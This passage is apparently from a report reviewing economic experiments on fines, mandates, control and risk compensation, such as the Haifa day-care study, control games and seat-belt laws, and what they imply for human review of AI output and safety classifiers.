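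The explanations also lead to different advice for anyone regulating AI. A company might, for example, start charging engineers $50 for every change they approve without reading. Under the information explanation, the harm comes from engineers who had vaguely feared losing their jobs and now believe that carelessness costs $50. The company could prevent this by making clear that it will still dismiss engineers who are repeatedly careless. Where a contract or professional licence already states the consequences, a new fine would give little such reassurance.

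If the purchase explanation is right, such a warning might not be enough, because engineers feel entitled to skip the reading once they have paid. The company would then do better to treat unread approvals as misconduct instead of fining engineers for them, or at least to make sure nobody could mistake the fine for a fee for skipping the reading.

The explanation that parents treated the fine as the price of being late does not extend to a classifier, because a classifier does not charge engineers for carelessness. But a classifier could still change what engineers know about their employer. If it stops a destructive command in a session that an engineer left unattended, and no manager ever mentions it, the engineer learns that leaving sessions unattended has no consequences, and would still know this after the classifier was removed.

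Gneezy and Rustichini also mention the possibility that parents' punctuality depends on what other parents do. A teacher who is already waiting with one child loses little by waiting with two, so parents who know that others will be late have less reason to hurry. A centre could therefore settle into either general punctuality or widespread lateness, and the fine may have moved the centres from the first to the second. The wording of the notice could have contributed, since the reason it gave for the fine was that "some parents have been coming late". A company that justifies a new penalty by complaining about unread approvals would likewise be telling its careful engineers that many of their colleagues don't read what they approve.

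### Doubts about the data

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein did not believe the study could have gone as described. Rubinstein (2005), in *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'*, objected that people in Israel rarely enforce rules, and he wanted to know how the researchers had collected their data. According to passages quoted in a post on the economics website Econlib, he learned that nobody had tried to check the accuracy of the research assistants' records, and he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. He blamed the researchers, referees who trust authors' data too much, and behavioural economists who publicised the paper uncritically. He also blamed himself for not writing a comment when he had known about the procedure.

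The fine itself could have affected the records of lateness. Once the bill depended on the list of latecomers, staff had a new reason to write down every name, and fuller lists would look like more lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini say that registering latecomers was common practice anyway. If fuller lists explained the whole increase, the counts should also have jumped in the first week of billing and dropped when billing stopped. They did neither, but there was no independent count to settle the question.

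A preliminary draft by Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), also called *A Fine is a Price*, covers eleven centres, seven of them with the fine, while the published paper covers ten and six. The additional centre averaged 6.3 late pickups a week both before and during the fine and 5.0 afterwards, so the fine made no visible difference there. According to a footnote in the published paper, the study began with twelve centres and the recordings from two were incomplete. The draft mentions only one incomplete centre, and its statistical analysis uses 140 weekly counts for the centres with the fine, a full 20 weeks for all seven. Gneezy and Rustichini may have discovered a problem with the records later, but the footnote does not specify what was missing.

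Lateness still roughly doubles when the omitted centre is included. The averages for the seven centres are 7.8 before the fine, 14.9 during it and 16.8 afterwards. But the omission makes the result look more uniform than it was, because the published paper includes only centres where lateness rose.

Gneezy and Rustichini ran the experiment again, partly in response to Rubinstein, and described it in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). They followed ten centres for 18 weeks and introduced the same 10-shekel fine in six. They adopted Rubinstein's suggestion that managers agree to take his calls about the study. One of the two researchers also interviewed parents, who confirmed that the centres collected the fine. The managers belonged to a private organisation that recommended either no fine or one of 10 shekels, so the fine was less artificial than it might seem. The short write-up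 does not report whether Rubinstein called anyone or mention an independent check of the counts.

Lateness again rose in the centres with the fine and stayed level in the others. This time it rose further after the fine ended, by a statistically significant amount, although the researchers observed only three weeks without the fine. They acknowledge that the standard tests they used are not strictly correct for these data.

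The new study also recorded each family separately. Families who were often late at the start tended to remain so, and in the centres with the fine their lateness also increased most. This fits poorly with the model by Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, which would suggest that a fine does the most damage among the most dutiful parents. If habitual latecomers felt the least duty to be on time, they had the least of it to lose. They may have been the parents with the most use for extra time. But the pattern does not show that duty was irrelevant, because a parent who finishes work at two has no reason to be late with or without a fine.

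Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the records from either study, or an independent repetition in real day-care centres.

### Surveys and laboratory games

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) tested the idea under more controlled conditions in *Is a fine still a price?*, using an online survey about the day-care situation. They randomly assigned participants to one of two fines or to a measure based on social norms, and asked how they would behave. A second survey did the same for reporting income to the tax authorities.

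In both surveys, fines reduced the misconduct, and participants expected others to respond the same way. When the fine ended, their answers returned to where they had started. Metcalf and colleagues also asked about reasons and found that the fine did not change participants' concerns about unstated consequences in the way the information explanation requires. They found very little sign that the fine displaced social motives. Participants did respond to the measure based on social norms, so the survey could detect such motives.

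These results are evidence against the idea that people generally see a fine as permission, but weaker evidence against the Haifa result itself. What people say they would do may differ from what they actually do, and a survey cannot reproduce the weeks in which parents learn what a day-care owner will tolerate. In Haifa, too, lateness fell in the first week of the fine, so anyone who measured only that week would have concluded that the fine worked.

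Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, observed what people did. Participants accepted a contract to do a tedious task and received their pay immediately. Anyone who failed to do the work kept the money but left a partner with more to do. Some faced no penalty, others had to pay the partner a small sum out of proportion to the extra work, and others a sum in proportion to it.

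Average performance was the same in all three conditions. Kornhauser and colleagues had measured how much weight each participant gave to other people's interests, and they found that the penalty reduced performance among those who cared about others and increased it among selfish participants by enough to offset the loss.

In a further condition, the money went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so participants could no longer think of it as compensation for the person they had let down. The penalty now increased performance among those who cared about others. Kornhauser and colleagues take this as causal evidence that people had been treating the payment as a price. At least where the payment matched the extra work, it could also be that considerate people reasonably felt less obliged to a partner who received fair compensation, without any change in their values.

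In the day-care centres, the money went to the owner, and the teacher who waited received nothing extra. In their 1998 draft, Gneezy and Rustichini consider whether parents wrongly assumed that the teachers were getting a share, which would have eased the parents' consciences. They thought this unlikely, because lateness stayed high after the fine was removed and there was no money to share. For AI, the laboratory result suggests that it matters who receives the penalty. An engineer whose employer compensates customers for each missed error may feel that the customers have been paid for the risk. The engineer has less excuse to think so if the penalty is a fine that goes to a regulator.

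Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, varied only the apparent timing of a penalty. In his online experiment, participants could take money from another person. Some had to pay a fixed fee before taking any, and others paid a fine of the same size afterwards. The fee reduced the total amount taken, but the fine had no significant effect. Under both penalties, people took money less often but took more when they did.

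Part of that increase could arise because people who want an equal split have to take more when there is a penalty. Suppose one person has 200 points and another has 800. The first person can equalize their points by taking 300. With a penalty of 100, that person has to take 350, which leaves both with 450. Teixeira therefore compared each choice with one in which the person started out poorer by the amount of the penalty, and people still took more when there was a penalty. His participants thought that fewer people would take money if there was a penalty, but that the penalty made taking a large amount more acceptable.

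A flat penalty encourages this reaction because it is the same for a great deal of harm as for a little. The Haifa fine was also flat, at 10 shekels whether the parent was fifteen minutes late or fifty, but the researchers counted only the number of late arrivals, not how late each parent was. In code review, a flat fine for an incomplete reading might persuade some engineers to read everything, but it would give those who had decided to skip a few files no further reason to read the rest.

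Independent experiments provide some evidence that the effect persists. In *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, Gächter and colleagues report eight laboratory experiments on gift exchange, in which one player makes an offer and the other can respond with more effort than self-interest would justify. Incentives could reduce this voluntary effort even after the experimenters removed them, and effort also fell among people who dealt with each other repeatedly.

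Larger penalties probably work better. Gneezy and Rustichini believed that a large enough fine would make parents arrive on time, and they observed informally that American centres with high charges for each period of lateness seemed to have few late parents. An article from Tec de Monterrey, a Mexican university, describes an Australian college that charges $10 per child for every extra 15 minutes and reports much less lateness. This is the college's own account, and it has no comparison group.

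The Haifa result is probably real for the centres where it occurred. It appeared twice, was too consistent to be luck, and holds when the missing centre is restored to the data. But the same two researchers produced both studies from counts that no outsider verified, and the later experiments did not reproduce an overall backfire. In other settings, a small fine may achieve nothing on average while changing who makes the effort, but the evidence does not justify expecting a fine for carelessness to make people more careless.

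A fine could do harm even if it left the total amount of reading unchanged. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one reviewer reads 60% of the changes assigned to her and finds 80% of the errors in what she reads, while a less conscientious colleague reads 20% and finds half. If each has 100 errors to find, together they catch 58. If a fine lowers her share to 50% and raises her colleague's to 30%, they read the same amount in total but catch only 55. If the two were equally skilled, the number of errors caught would not change.

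### Late parents and people who check AI

A teacher sees each late parent arrive, so the centre detects every offence. Careless checking is much harder to detect. An engineer who approves a command after two seconds may or may not have read it, and the employer will usually find out only if something goes wrong. Penalties for careless checking are therefore likely to be rare and to follow serious harm, whereas the parents paid a small, certain charge each time. It is hard for people to treat a penalty as a price when they don't know whether they will have to pay it or how much it will be.

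Guilt may also matter less for reviewers than it did for the parents. The parents were inconveniencing a teacher they saw every day, who looked after their child. A reviewer's carelessness more often affects strangers, or only the reviewer's own project. A fine cannot relieve much guilt if reviewers feel little to begin with.

The parents decided when to leave for the centre, but people who check AI at work have managers who set the number of cases per day and may want them done quickly. Reviewers would experience a fine on the company as a new procedure or a different workload, and the effect on checking might depend more on how much time the company allows than on anyone's sense of duty. Even a careful reviewer can also miss an error, whereas a parent who wants to arrive on time usually can.

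The information explanation may carry over best to the review of AI output. According to it, parents held back because they did not know what frequent lateness would lead to, and they found out from the fine. Reviewers can draw a similar conclusion without a fine. Someone who approves a hundred commands unread, and sees no harm and hears no complaint, comes to believe that skipping the reading is safe, even if it is not.

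## Experiments and surveys on control, rules and mandates

Most rules about checking AI require a minimum amount of checking rather than putting a price on it. For example, a person must open the file, review the decision or sign the form before anything happens. Such a rule gets some checking from people who would otherwise have done none, but it may also discourage people who would have done more. Economists have measured both effects in games where one player can control another.

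### A compulsory minimum

In the best-known of these games, one player, the agent, has 120 units and decides how many to give to another, the principal, who receives two units for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal can either leave the agent free or require a minimum, which is 10 units in the medium version of the game. A selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly 10 when controlled, so if all agents were selfish, every principal should require the minimum.

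Falk and Kosfeld introduced the game in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) and found that most agents gave less when the principal controlled them. The minimum did not stop anyone from giving more than 10, so these agents chose to hold back. Most of them said they saw the principal's decision as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. In the 10-unit version, principals who imposed the minimum lost more from this reaction than they gained.

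Falk and Kosfeld also varied the size of the minimum, and the principal's payoff neither rose nor fell steadily as the minimum increased. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose half the agents would freely give 40 and the other half nothing, for an average of 20. Suppose also that any minimum annoys the generous half, who then give only 20, or the minimum if that is higher. A minimum of 5 lowers the average to 12.5, and a minimum of 10 lowers it to 15. A minimum of 20 restores the average to 20, and a minimum of 30 raises it to 30. The lowest minimum does the most harm because it annoys the generous half as much as a higher one would, but gets much less from the selfish half.

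Later experiments found a smaller reaction. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) repeated the 10-unit version in a replication also called *The Hidden Costs of Control*. Agents again held back when controlled, but the loss did not exceed the gain from control, and most principals chose to impose the minimum. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) reported four repetitions of the low and medium versions, with 476 students. These largely confirmed that agents hold back when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefit. In Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's terms, this is ordinary rather than strong crowding out.

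Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their participants the original study's questionnaire, which asks how motivated people would be in various imaginary jobs. Participants expressed about as much hostility to control as Falk and Kosfeld's had, although they had reacted more mildly in the game. To find out why, the researchers ran the game with another 228 people and paid everyone a flat fee, so that no one's choices affected anyone's earnings. This time the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem to resent control more when acting on that resentment costs them nothing. This is a reason for caution about any survey that asks how people would respond to a rule.

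### A weakly enforced rule

Many real rules are easy to evade, unlike the minimum in Falk and Kosfeld's game. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) studied such a rule in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*. In the summer of 1998 they ran a game with 112 villagers in three parts of rural Colombia where people depend on local forests for wood. The villagers played in groups of eight. In each round, every player decided how to divide eight months between gathering firewood and working for a wage. Gathering firewood benefited the player more than wage work, but the more the group gathered, the more the soil eroded and the worse everyone's water became.

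The group did best if each player gathered for one month. Purely selfish players would each gather for six months and earn about 24% as much. If seven players gather for two months each, the eighth earns 776 points by gathering for eight months but only 652 by gathering for three. Choosing three months instead of eight gives the eighth player 124 fewer points and each of the others 71 more.

With no rule and no chance to talk, the villagers gathered for an average of between four and four and a half months, which fell between selfish and fully cooperative behavior. The researchers then told five of the fourteen groups that nobody should gather for more than one month. Each player had a one in sixteen chance of inspection per round, and the fine was 100 points for every month over the limit. The others could see who had been inspected but not whether that person was fined.

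Each extra month brought an average fine of 6.25 points. Under the game's payoff formula, a player in a group where everybody obeyed could gain about 43 points by gathering for a second month. Inspections would have needed to be about seven times as frequent to make obedience worthwhile for a selfish player. Cardenas and colleagues made enforcement weak on purpose, because rural regulators in poor countries rarely have the money for more. Standard theory still predicted that the rule would reduce selfish players' gathering a little, from six months to five, and raise their expected earnings by 73%.

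In the first round under the rule, gathering fell to less than two months. It then gradually rose again as players learned that they lost little by breaking the rule and that others were breaking it. Over the last three rounds it averaged 4.13 months, statistically no different from the level just before the rule.

The researchers also measured each player's restraint, meaning how many fewer months the player spent gathering than would have been most profitable given what the rest of the group did. One of the five groups behaved so differently from the rest that the table lists it separately. The figures of 3.2 months and 523 points are calculated from the other averages.

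| Groups under the rule | Restraint, last three rounds before the rule | Restraint, last three rounds under it | Points per round before | Points per round at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3.53 months | 1.66 months | 403 | 366 |
| Four similar groups | 3.2 months | 0.39 months | 373 | 296 |
| The fifth group | 4.83 months | 6.75 months | 523 | 641 |

In four groups, restraint had practically disappeared by the end. The weak enforcement mattered because frequent inspections would have held even selfish players to one month of gathering, and without any rule the villagers held back partly for their neighbours' sake. Under the weak rule, they came to decide how much to gather by what they themselves would gain, and they stood to gain more by breaking the rule.

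The case against the rule is incomplete, however. Over all nine rounds the five groups averaged 449 points per round, up from 377 before the rule, because they earned so much in the early rounds. The harm appears only in the later rounds. The earnings are also net of fines, which at 4.13 months would come to about 20 points per round, more than half of the overall fall from 403 to 366. Fines cannot explain the 77-point fall in the four similar groups. But every group got either the rule or the chance to talk, so the experiment doesn't show how players would have behaved with neither.

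The fifth group fits poorly with the model by Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, in which the most public-spirited people have the most public spirit to lose. This group showed more restraint than the others at the start, and even more under the rule. Perhaps its members thought the rule confirmed what they already believed was right, but one group of eight is weak evidence.

The nine groups without the rule could talk for three minutes between rounds. They could not threaten each other or agree to share the money, and they still chose in private. Gathering fell from 4.39 months to 3.53, earnings rose from 370 points to 471, and the improvement lasted. By the end, these groups earned about 26% more than the groups under the rule. An employer worried about careless review might therefore get more from regular conversations among reviewers than from a rule it cannot enforce.

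### Attitudes to mandates in Germany

*An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) reports an April 2022 survey of 3,306 Germans about real policies. The sample used quotas to match the population by age, gender, education and region. The questions covered five climate measures, such as eating less meat and keeping cars out of city centres, and most respondents also answered questions about five Covid measures. Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how far they agreed with following each measure themselves, once assuming the government strongly recommended it and once assuming the government required it and checked compliance.

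Enforcement lowered agreement considerably. 63% of respondents agreed (a rating of 3 or 4) with heating their living room to no more than 21°C if the limit was voluntary, but only 25% did if the government enforced it. The share choosing the lowest rating rose from 11% to 43%. Across the ten measures, between a fifth of respondents (for masks) and three fifths (for eating less meat) opposed the measure once it was compulsory. The average drop in agreement was 52% larger for the climate measures than for the Covid ones, so the size of the reaction depends a good deal on what the law requires. The survey's figures cannot be used to predict the reaction to a law about reviewing AI decisions.

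Respondents who considered themselves more altruistic agreed more with voluntary measures and reacted more strongly against enforcement. This fits the model by Bowles and Polanía-Reyes. For the climate measures, the feeling that the mandate restricted one's freedom best predicted a negative reaction.

People who believed a measure worked usually minded enforcement much less. Those most convinced that masks and travel limits worked agreed more with these measures when they were compulsory, a clear case of crowding in. Belief made no such difference for rules on meat and room temperature, which Schmelz and Bowles suggest people experience as an intrusion into their personal space. They also warn that the belief may not be the cause, since a keen driver who dislikes car bans may find it convenient to think the bans do nothing for the climate.

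The researchers tested two ways of presenting climate mandates that they expected to soften the reaction. One stressed that people who shirked would be punished, which should reassure those who cooperate only if others do. The other presented limiting one's carbon footprint as a shared moral duty. Neither made any real difference, so telling employees that compulsory review expresses the company's values probably would not reduce their resistance much.

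Schmelz and Bowles deliberately asked whether people were comfortable with the behaviour, not whether they would obey. They presume that most Germans would say they would comply with a mandate. Obedience is enough for some policies, since a living room at 21°C uses the same fuel whether or not its owner is resentful. But a loss of willingness could ruin a review, because a law can make a reviewer open a file but cannot easily make the reviewer think about it.

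It is less certain that enforcement reduces willingness that much. The respondents had nothing at stake, and Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found inflated hidden costs under that same condition. In earlier waves of the survey, agreement with voluntary Covid measures predicted how many people later got vaccinated or used the contact tracing app, but this supports only the answers about voluntary measures. Respondents also saw both versions of each question, which could have encouraged them to exaggerate the contrast. However, an earlier Covid survey that gave each person just one version produced similar results.

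Schmelz and Bowles do not advise governments against mandates. In their model, electric cars become cheaper to own as more people own them, because charging stations multiply and factories produce at larger scale. A temporary ban on petrol cars in city centres weakens people's green motives but also makes petrol cars less useful. If the ban pushes the share of electric cars past a tipping point, sales keep growing after it ends. If people resent the ban too much, there is no tipping point and the ban would have to be permanent.

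Compulsory review of AI decisions could have the same mixed effects. It might irritate people who already reviewed carefully, but it would also create a market for training and for tools that make reviewing easier. Both could keep people reviewing even if they never felt much duty to do it.

### Rules that strengthen a norm

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed fifty experiments with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries, looking for both crowding in and crowding out. Incentives strengthened people's social motives (crowding in) in 31% of the studies, but weakening (crowding out) was more common. About half of the studies fit the explanation that the incentive changed how people saw the situation. Smaller shares fit three other mechanisms, and some studies fit more than one.

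The 31% is a share of studies, counted whatever the size of the effect, and the experiments all involved situations in which people had some reason to be generous. It is therefore not the probability that a new law would strengthen checking. Several of the positive cases involved repeated dealings between the same people or punishment by fellow players, rather than an outside rule. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes observe that crowding in seems to occur more often in games with more than three players. That makes it more likely among a team of reviewers who depend on one another than between one reviewer and one boss.

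In a later experiment in Colombian villages, Cardenas had 265 villagers play a game about sharing a natural resource and told them how much it would be best for each to take. Without a fine, they took 44% less than selfish players would have. With a small fine, they took 55% less than selfish players would have under the same fine. Raising the fine had almost no further effect, so the fine seems to have worked mainly by reminding players that the resource belonged to everyone. This result is hard to reconcile with the firewood game, where the one-month limit also told players the best amount to aim for, but the effect wore off.

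In another Colombian experiment, with 128 villagers, even a low fine kept cooperation from declining. In groups that voted against a fine, cooperation started high and then gradually fell. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that when there is a small fine, cooperative people don't have to punish free riders by ceasing to cooperate themselves. Similarly, a conscientious engineer who sees colleagues approve code without reading it may stop reading it too, and a modest penalty for those colleagues might keep her reading.

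Rules can also reinforce a stated duty. Galbiati and Vertova told Italian students how much they were obliged to contribute to a shared fund, but did not make the obligation binding. Contributions rose, and rose further when a weak reward and penalty were added. A stronger incentive had no additional effect, and the strong incentive without the stated duty had no effect. The penalty apparently worked by making the duty more serious, which is nearly the opposite of how people usually explain the effect of the day-care fine.

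Who chooses the rule also matters. In an experiment by Tyran and Feld with 102 Swiss students, a mild penalty for contributing too little made no significant difference when the experimenters imposed it. Contributions were much higher when the students had voted for the penalty. This may be partly because the vote showed each student that most of the others intended to cooperate.

In Serra's bribery game, played by 180 British students, inspections from above did not reduce the number of officials who demanded bribes, and the officials who still demanded them asked for larger ones. Fewer officials were corrupt when citizens could also report them. The people affected by an AI decision might similarly be better than a distant auditor at getting its human reviewer to check carefully, provided they can find out when a review was careless.

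A compulsory rule can raise effort while it is in force but leave it lower than before once the rule ends. In an Australian experiment, a compulsory minimum increased students' contributions to a shared fund for four rounds. After the experimenters removed the minimum, contributions were 20% lower than before it began. If a company makes review compulsory as a trial, voluntary checking may therefore not return to its old level when the trial ends.

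### When review becomes mandatory or automatic

Most of the people in these experiments were students or villagers facing a rule inside a game. Professionals already have managers who tell them what to do, so an instruction to review AI output may not seem insulting to them. But professionals can react badly to a rule that replaces discretion. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that in 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the next year they took 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. The cancelled bonuses may have caused part of that increase, but the firefighters had evidently been taking far less leave than the old system allowed.

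The damage a mandate can do therefore depends on how much careful review people were already doing. The risk is greatest if the rule sets a minimum and implies that nothing more is expected.

How much a mandate increases checking depends on what the employer can verify. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, a minimum of 10 units guaranteed at least 10 units, but a rule that reviewers must spend five minutes on each file guarantees only that the file is open for five minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful reviewer reads each file for twelve minutes and a careless one doesn't read at all, an average of six. The rule annoys the careful reviewer, who cuts back to eight minutes. The average rises to six and a half if the careless reviewer now reads for five minutes, but falls to four if that reviewer just leaves the file open. The reassuring results from Ziegelmeyer and colleagues come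 from a game where the minimum was enforced, so they apply to review only if the employer can measure actual checking, for instance by planting known errors.

The firewood game also suggests that studies of such rules should continue past the first few weeks. A study of only the first three rounds under the rule would have found that earnings rose to 537 points, the highest those groups reached. A legal duty of review, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, might look equally successful in its first months, before reviewers learn how rarely anyone checks on them.

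Reviewers may find it harder to keep believing their work is useful when checking AI than when doing most other tasks. In the German survey, people who thought a measure was effective were usually more willing to accept it as a duty. But someone reviewing a very accurate system may go months without finding an error and reasonably start to question the purpose of the review. Improving the system would then make compulsory review seem more pointless to reviewers, even if the rare remaining errors were serious. Telling reviewers about errors their colleagues have caught could help, provided colleagues have caught some.

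This evidence applies less directly to automated review than to mandatory review, because a classifier gives the engineer no orders. It could still offend engineers if management said it was installing the classifier because they were not reading. It could also weaken their sense of duty. Cardenas and colleagues cite Ostman's suggestion that outside control of a shared resource shifts responsibility to the regulator and frees individuals from their moral obligations. A classifier might do this more thoroughly than a law requiring review, which at least leaves the reviewing to people. None of these experiments tested that, since in all of them only a person could perform the generous act.

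## Risk compensation in traffic and product safety

If a classifier reduces checking, it may well do so through risk compensation, which researchers have looked for among drivers and parents since the 1970s. They try to measure the offset, the share of a safeguard's expected benefit that is lost because people take less care. At an offset of 100% the safeguard has no net benefit, and above 100% it does harm. The developer in the sandbox example, who cut reading time from nine minutes to four, had an offset of one third.

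### American car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring several safety features in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices.

Peltzman's 1975 study tested this with national figures on road deaths over time. The result he put forward "most confidently", in a passage that the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes, was that the rules had not affected the death rate. His figures implied that a rise in pedestrian deaths offset virtually all of the fall in deaths inside cars, and that non-fatal accidents also increased. Risk compensation would produce this pattern, because a seat belt can hardly harm a pedestrian except by changing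 how someone drives.

Critics objected mainly to Peltzman's statistics. His estimate depends on a forecast of how many people would have died without the rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 people died in a year and his model forecast 50,000, so the rules seem to have saved nobody. A rival model that fits the earlier years equally well might forecast 56,000, which would mean the rules saved 6,000 lives. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which includes Peltzman's reply, Joksch built a trend model of pedestrian deaths to illustrate how people misuse such models. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* notes that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among people in cars.

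*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984), a later study that also used time-series data, found some signs of less careful driving, but the engineering benefits were much larger. *Risk-Taking and Rulemaking* (Underhill, 2013), a legal article on risk compensation, quotes the law professor David Sklansky's similar view that any such effect is far smaller than Peltzman suggested.

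### Seat-belt laws

American seat-belt laws allowed a better test because states adopted them in different years. New York passed the first in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, could compare each state with others in the same year instead of relying on a forecast. They also had figures on how many people wore belts, mostly from observers posted at intersections.

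They counted deaths among people in cars (about 35,000 a year) separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists (about 5,000 a year). Seat belts can save people in cars, but they can also endanger both groups if drivers become careless. Belts can affect pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists only by changing how people drive.

The answer depended heavily on the method. The table gives the estimated change in deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by 10%, calculated from the published coefficients.

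| Comparison | Deaths in cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Between states | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Within each state over time | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Using only changes in belt use that the laws explain | −1.3% | −0.4% (not significant) |

People buckle up more where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths would rise together even if belts made nobody careless. The first row is therefore weaker evidence for Peltzman than it looks, though some earlier studies read similar figures as support for him. The estimate in the last row addresses this problem by using only the part of belt use that changes in the law predict. Cohen and Einav argue that the timing of those changes depended on legislative politics, not on trends in road deaths.

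The study found no significant sign of risk compensation, but its estimate for people outside cars is imprecise. At the unfavourable end of the 95% range, a 10% rise in belt use would increase deaths among them by about 2%. Even then, raising belt use from 68% to the federal target of 90% would save at least 1,500 people inside cars each year, while roughly 300 more people outside them would die.

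In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars, which did not fit their other results. The increase disappeared in another version, and they did not explain it. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. The stricter laws reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9%, and the main estimates again showed no effect on deaths outside cars. However, when they gave populous states more weight, moving from a lenient to a strict law was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions. The offset from seat belts is therefore probably small, but it may not be zero.

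Seat belts saved fewer lives than the government had expected. It estimated that 90% belt use would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. Cohen and Einav attribute the shortfall to the government's method of estimating belt use. Cautious people are also the most likely to obey a new belt law, so the first people to start wearing belts are drivers who seldom crash. Neither explanation involves risk compensation. A company could mistake a similar shortfall for compensation if it made a classifier voluntary. If its most careful engineers adopt the classifier first, it will prevent little damage even though they check as carefully as before.

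### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels turning under hard braking, so the car stays more stable on a wet road. According to an analysis of past crashes, fitting them to every car in Germany could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%. In Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, so cautious drivers could not choose the safer cars. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports that the researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

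The two groups crashed about equally often overall, but in different ways. The researchers concluded that drivers became less cautious, which completely offset the safety benefit of the brakes and would keep them ineffective in the long run. They identified six ways this happened, including that drivers who felt safer paid less attention. Passengers and other road users shared the added risk, because a taxi crash usually endangers someone besides the driver.

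Equal crash rates are weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests, because crash numbers vary a good deal by chance. A fleet study would need more than 700 crashes in the group with ordinary brakes to have a 50% chance of detecting a 10% reduction at the usual significance level. Crash counts can also miss a change in severity.

Other evidence on these brakes counts against risk compensation. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, found that they had no effect on how people drove, especially in normal conditions. TRL, a British transport research organisation, reported more accidents among older men and women in cars with the brakes, even when they knew about the system. TRL suggested that some drivers could not benefit from the brakes, perhaps because younger men are physically better able to use them as intended. A safety device can therefore disappoint because people use it badly, even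 if no one has decided to take more risk.

Taxi drivers may nevertheless be unusually prone to compensate. They drive all day, so they have time to learn what the brakes can do, and arriving sooner can mean another fare. Underhill cites a study by Sagberg and colleagues, who found that taxi drivers compensated more for devices that make an accident less likely than for devices that make it less harmful. The simple model of precaution predicts no such difference, because halving the chance of a loss and halving its size reduce the expected loss equally. But drivers notice better brakes on every journey and may never see their airbag open. By analogy, a developer might relax more with a classifier that visibly stops bad commands than with a backup that makes the damage reversible.

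### Medicine caps and cigarette lighters

In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required protective caps on aspirin and some other medicines. The economist Kip Viscusi found no downward shift in the rate of child poisonings from aspirin, while poisonings from other painkillers rose. Wichita Liberty's post *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* quotes his figures from 1984. The painkiller poisoning rate among children under five rose from 1.1 per 1,000 in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. Growing sales explained some of the rise, but 47% of the rise came from an unexplained jump beginning in 1972. Viscusi attributed 3,500 additional poisonings a year to the caps, but the post wrongly describes these poisonings as deaths.

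If Viscusi was right, parents' reduced care fully offset the benefit of the caps for aspirin, and the rule did harm overall. Children bore the risk, though their parents decided how much care to take. Viscusi attributed this to a "lulling effect", in which parents overestimated the caps and became less careful with medicines in general. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* reports a similar pattern, with more poisonings from related products that had no protective cap.

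The spillover is plausible because one precaution often protects against several hazards. A parent who stops locking the medicine cabinet exposes the child to everything in it, including bottles with ordinary caps. A developer used to working with a classifier might also stop reading commands in another tool that has none. A study of only the tool with the classifier would miss any resulting harm in the other.

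The raw figures are much more favourable to the caps. The CDC, the American public health agency, reported that young children's accidental ingestions of aspirin and its substitutes had fallen by 65% since the packaging law. Deaths among children under five fell from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978. Both accounts can be accurate about aspirin, because Viscusi asked whether poisonings fell faster than before, not whether they fell. His answer depends on a forecast of what would have happened without caps, so it is open to the same objection as Peltzman's. The least certain part of his argument is the harm to children from other painkillers, since other changes after 1972 could have contributed to the jump.

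Adults also defeat the caps for reasons unrelated to feeling safe. *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children* (Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues, 2020) examined 4,496 calls to American poison centres about children who had got hold of pills or similar medicines. In 51.5% of the cases involving prescription drugs, someone had already taken the medicine out of its original packaging. People had often moved pills to another container to remember to take them or to travel with them, and others had dropped a pill or left it out. These adults were avoiding an inconvenience, much as a developer does when turning off a sandbox because it blocks a legitimate download. A better warning about the limits of sandboxes would not help that developer.

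Results for cigarette lighters were more encouraging. Viscusi and Cavallo (1994), in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, placed child-resistant lighters in 200 households. Parents' perception of the danger fell by 38% and their concern with safety fell by 37%. Nearly half thought that parents would be less careful about where they left such lighters. But only 5% of the children could work the new lighter, compared with 38% for an ordinary one. If injuries depended only on how often children found a lighter and whether they could light it, children would have had to find one more than seven times as often to cancel the benefit.

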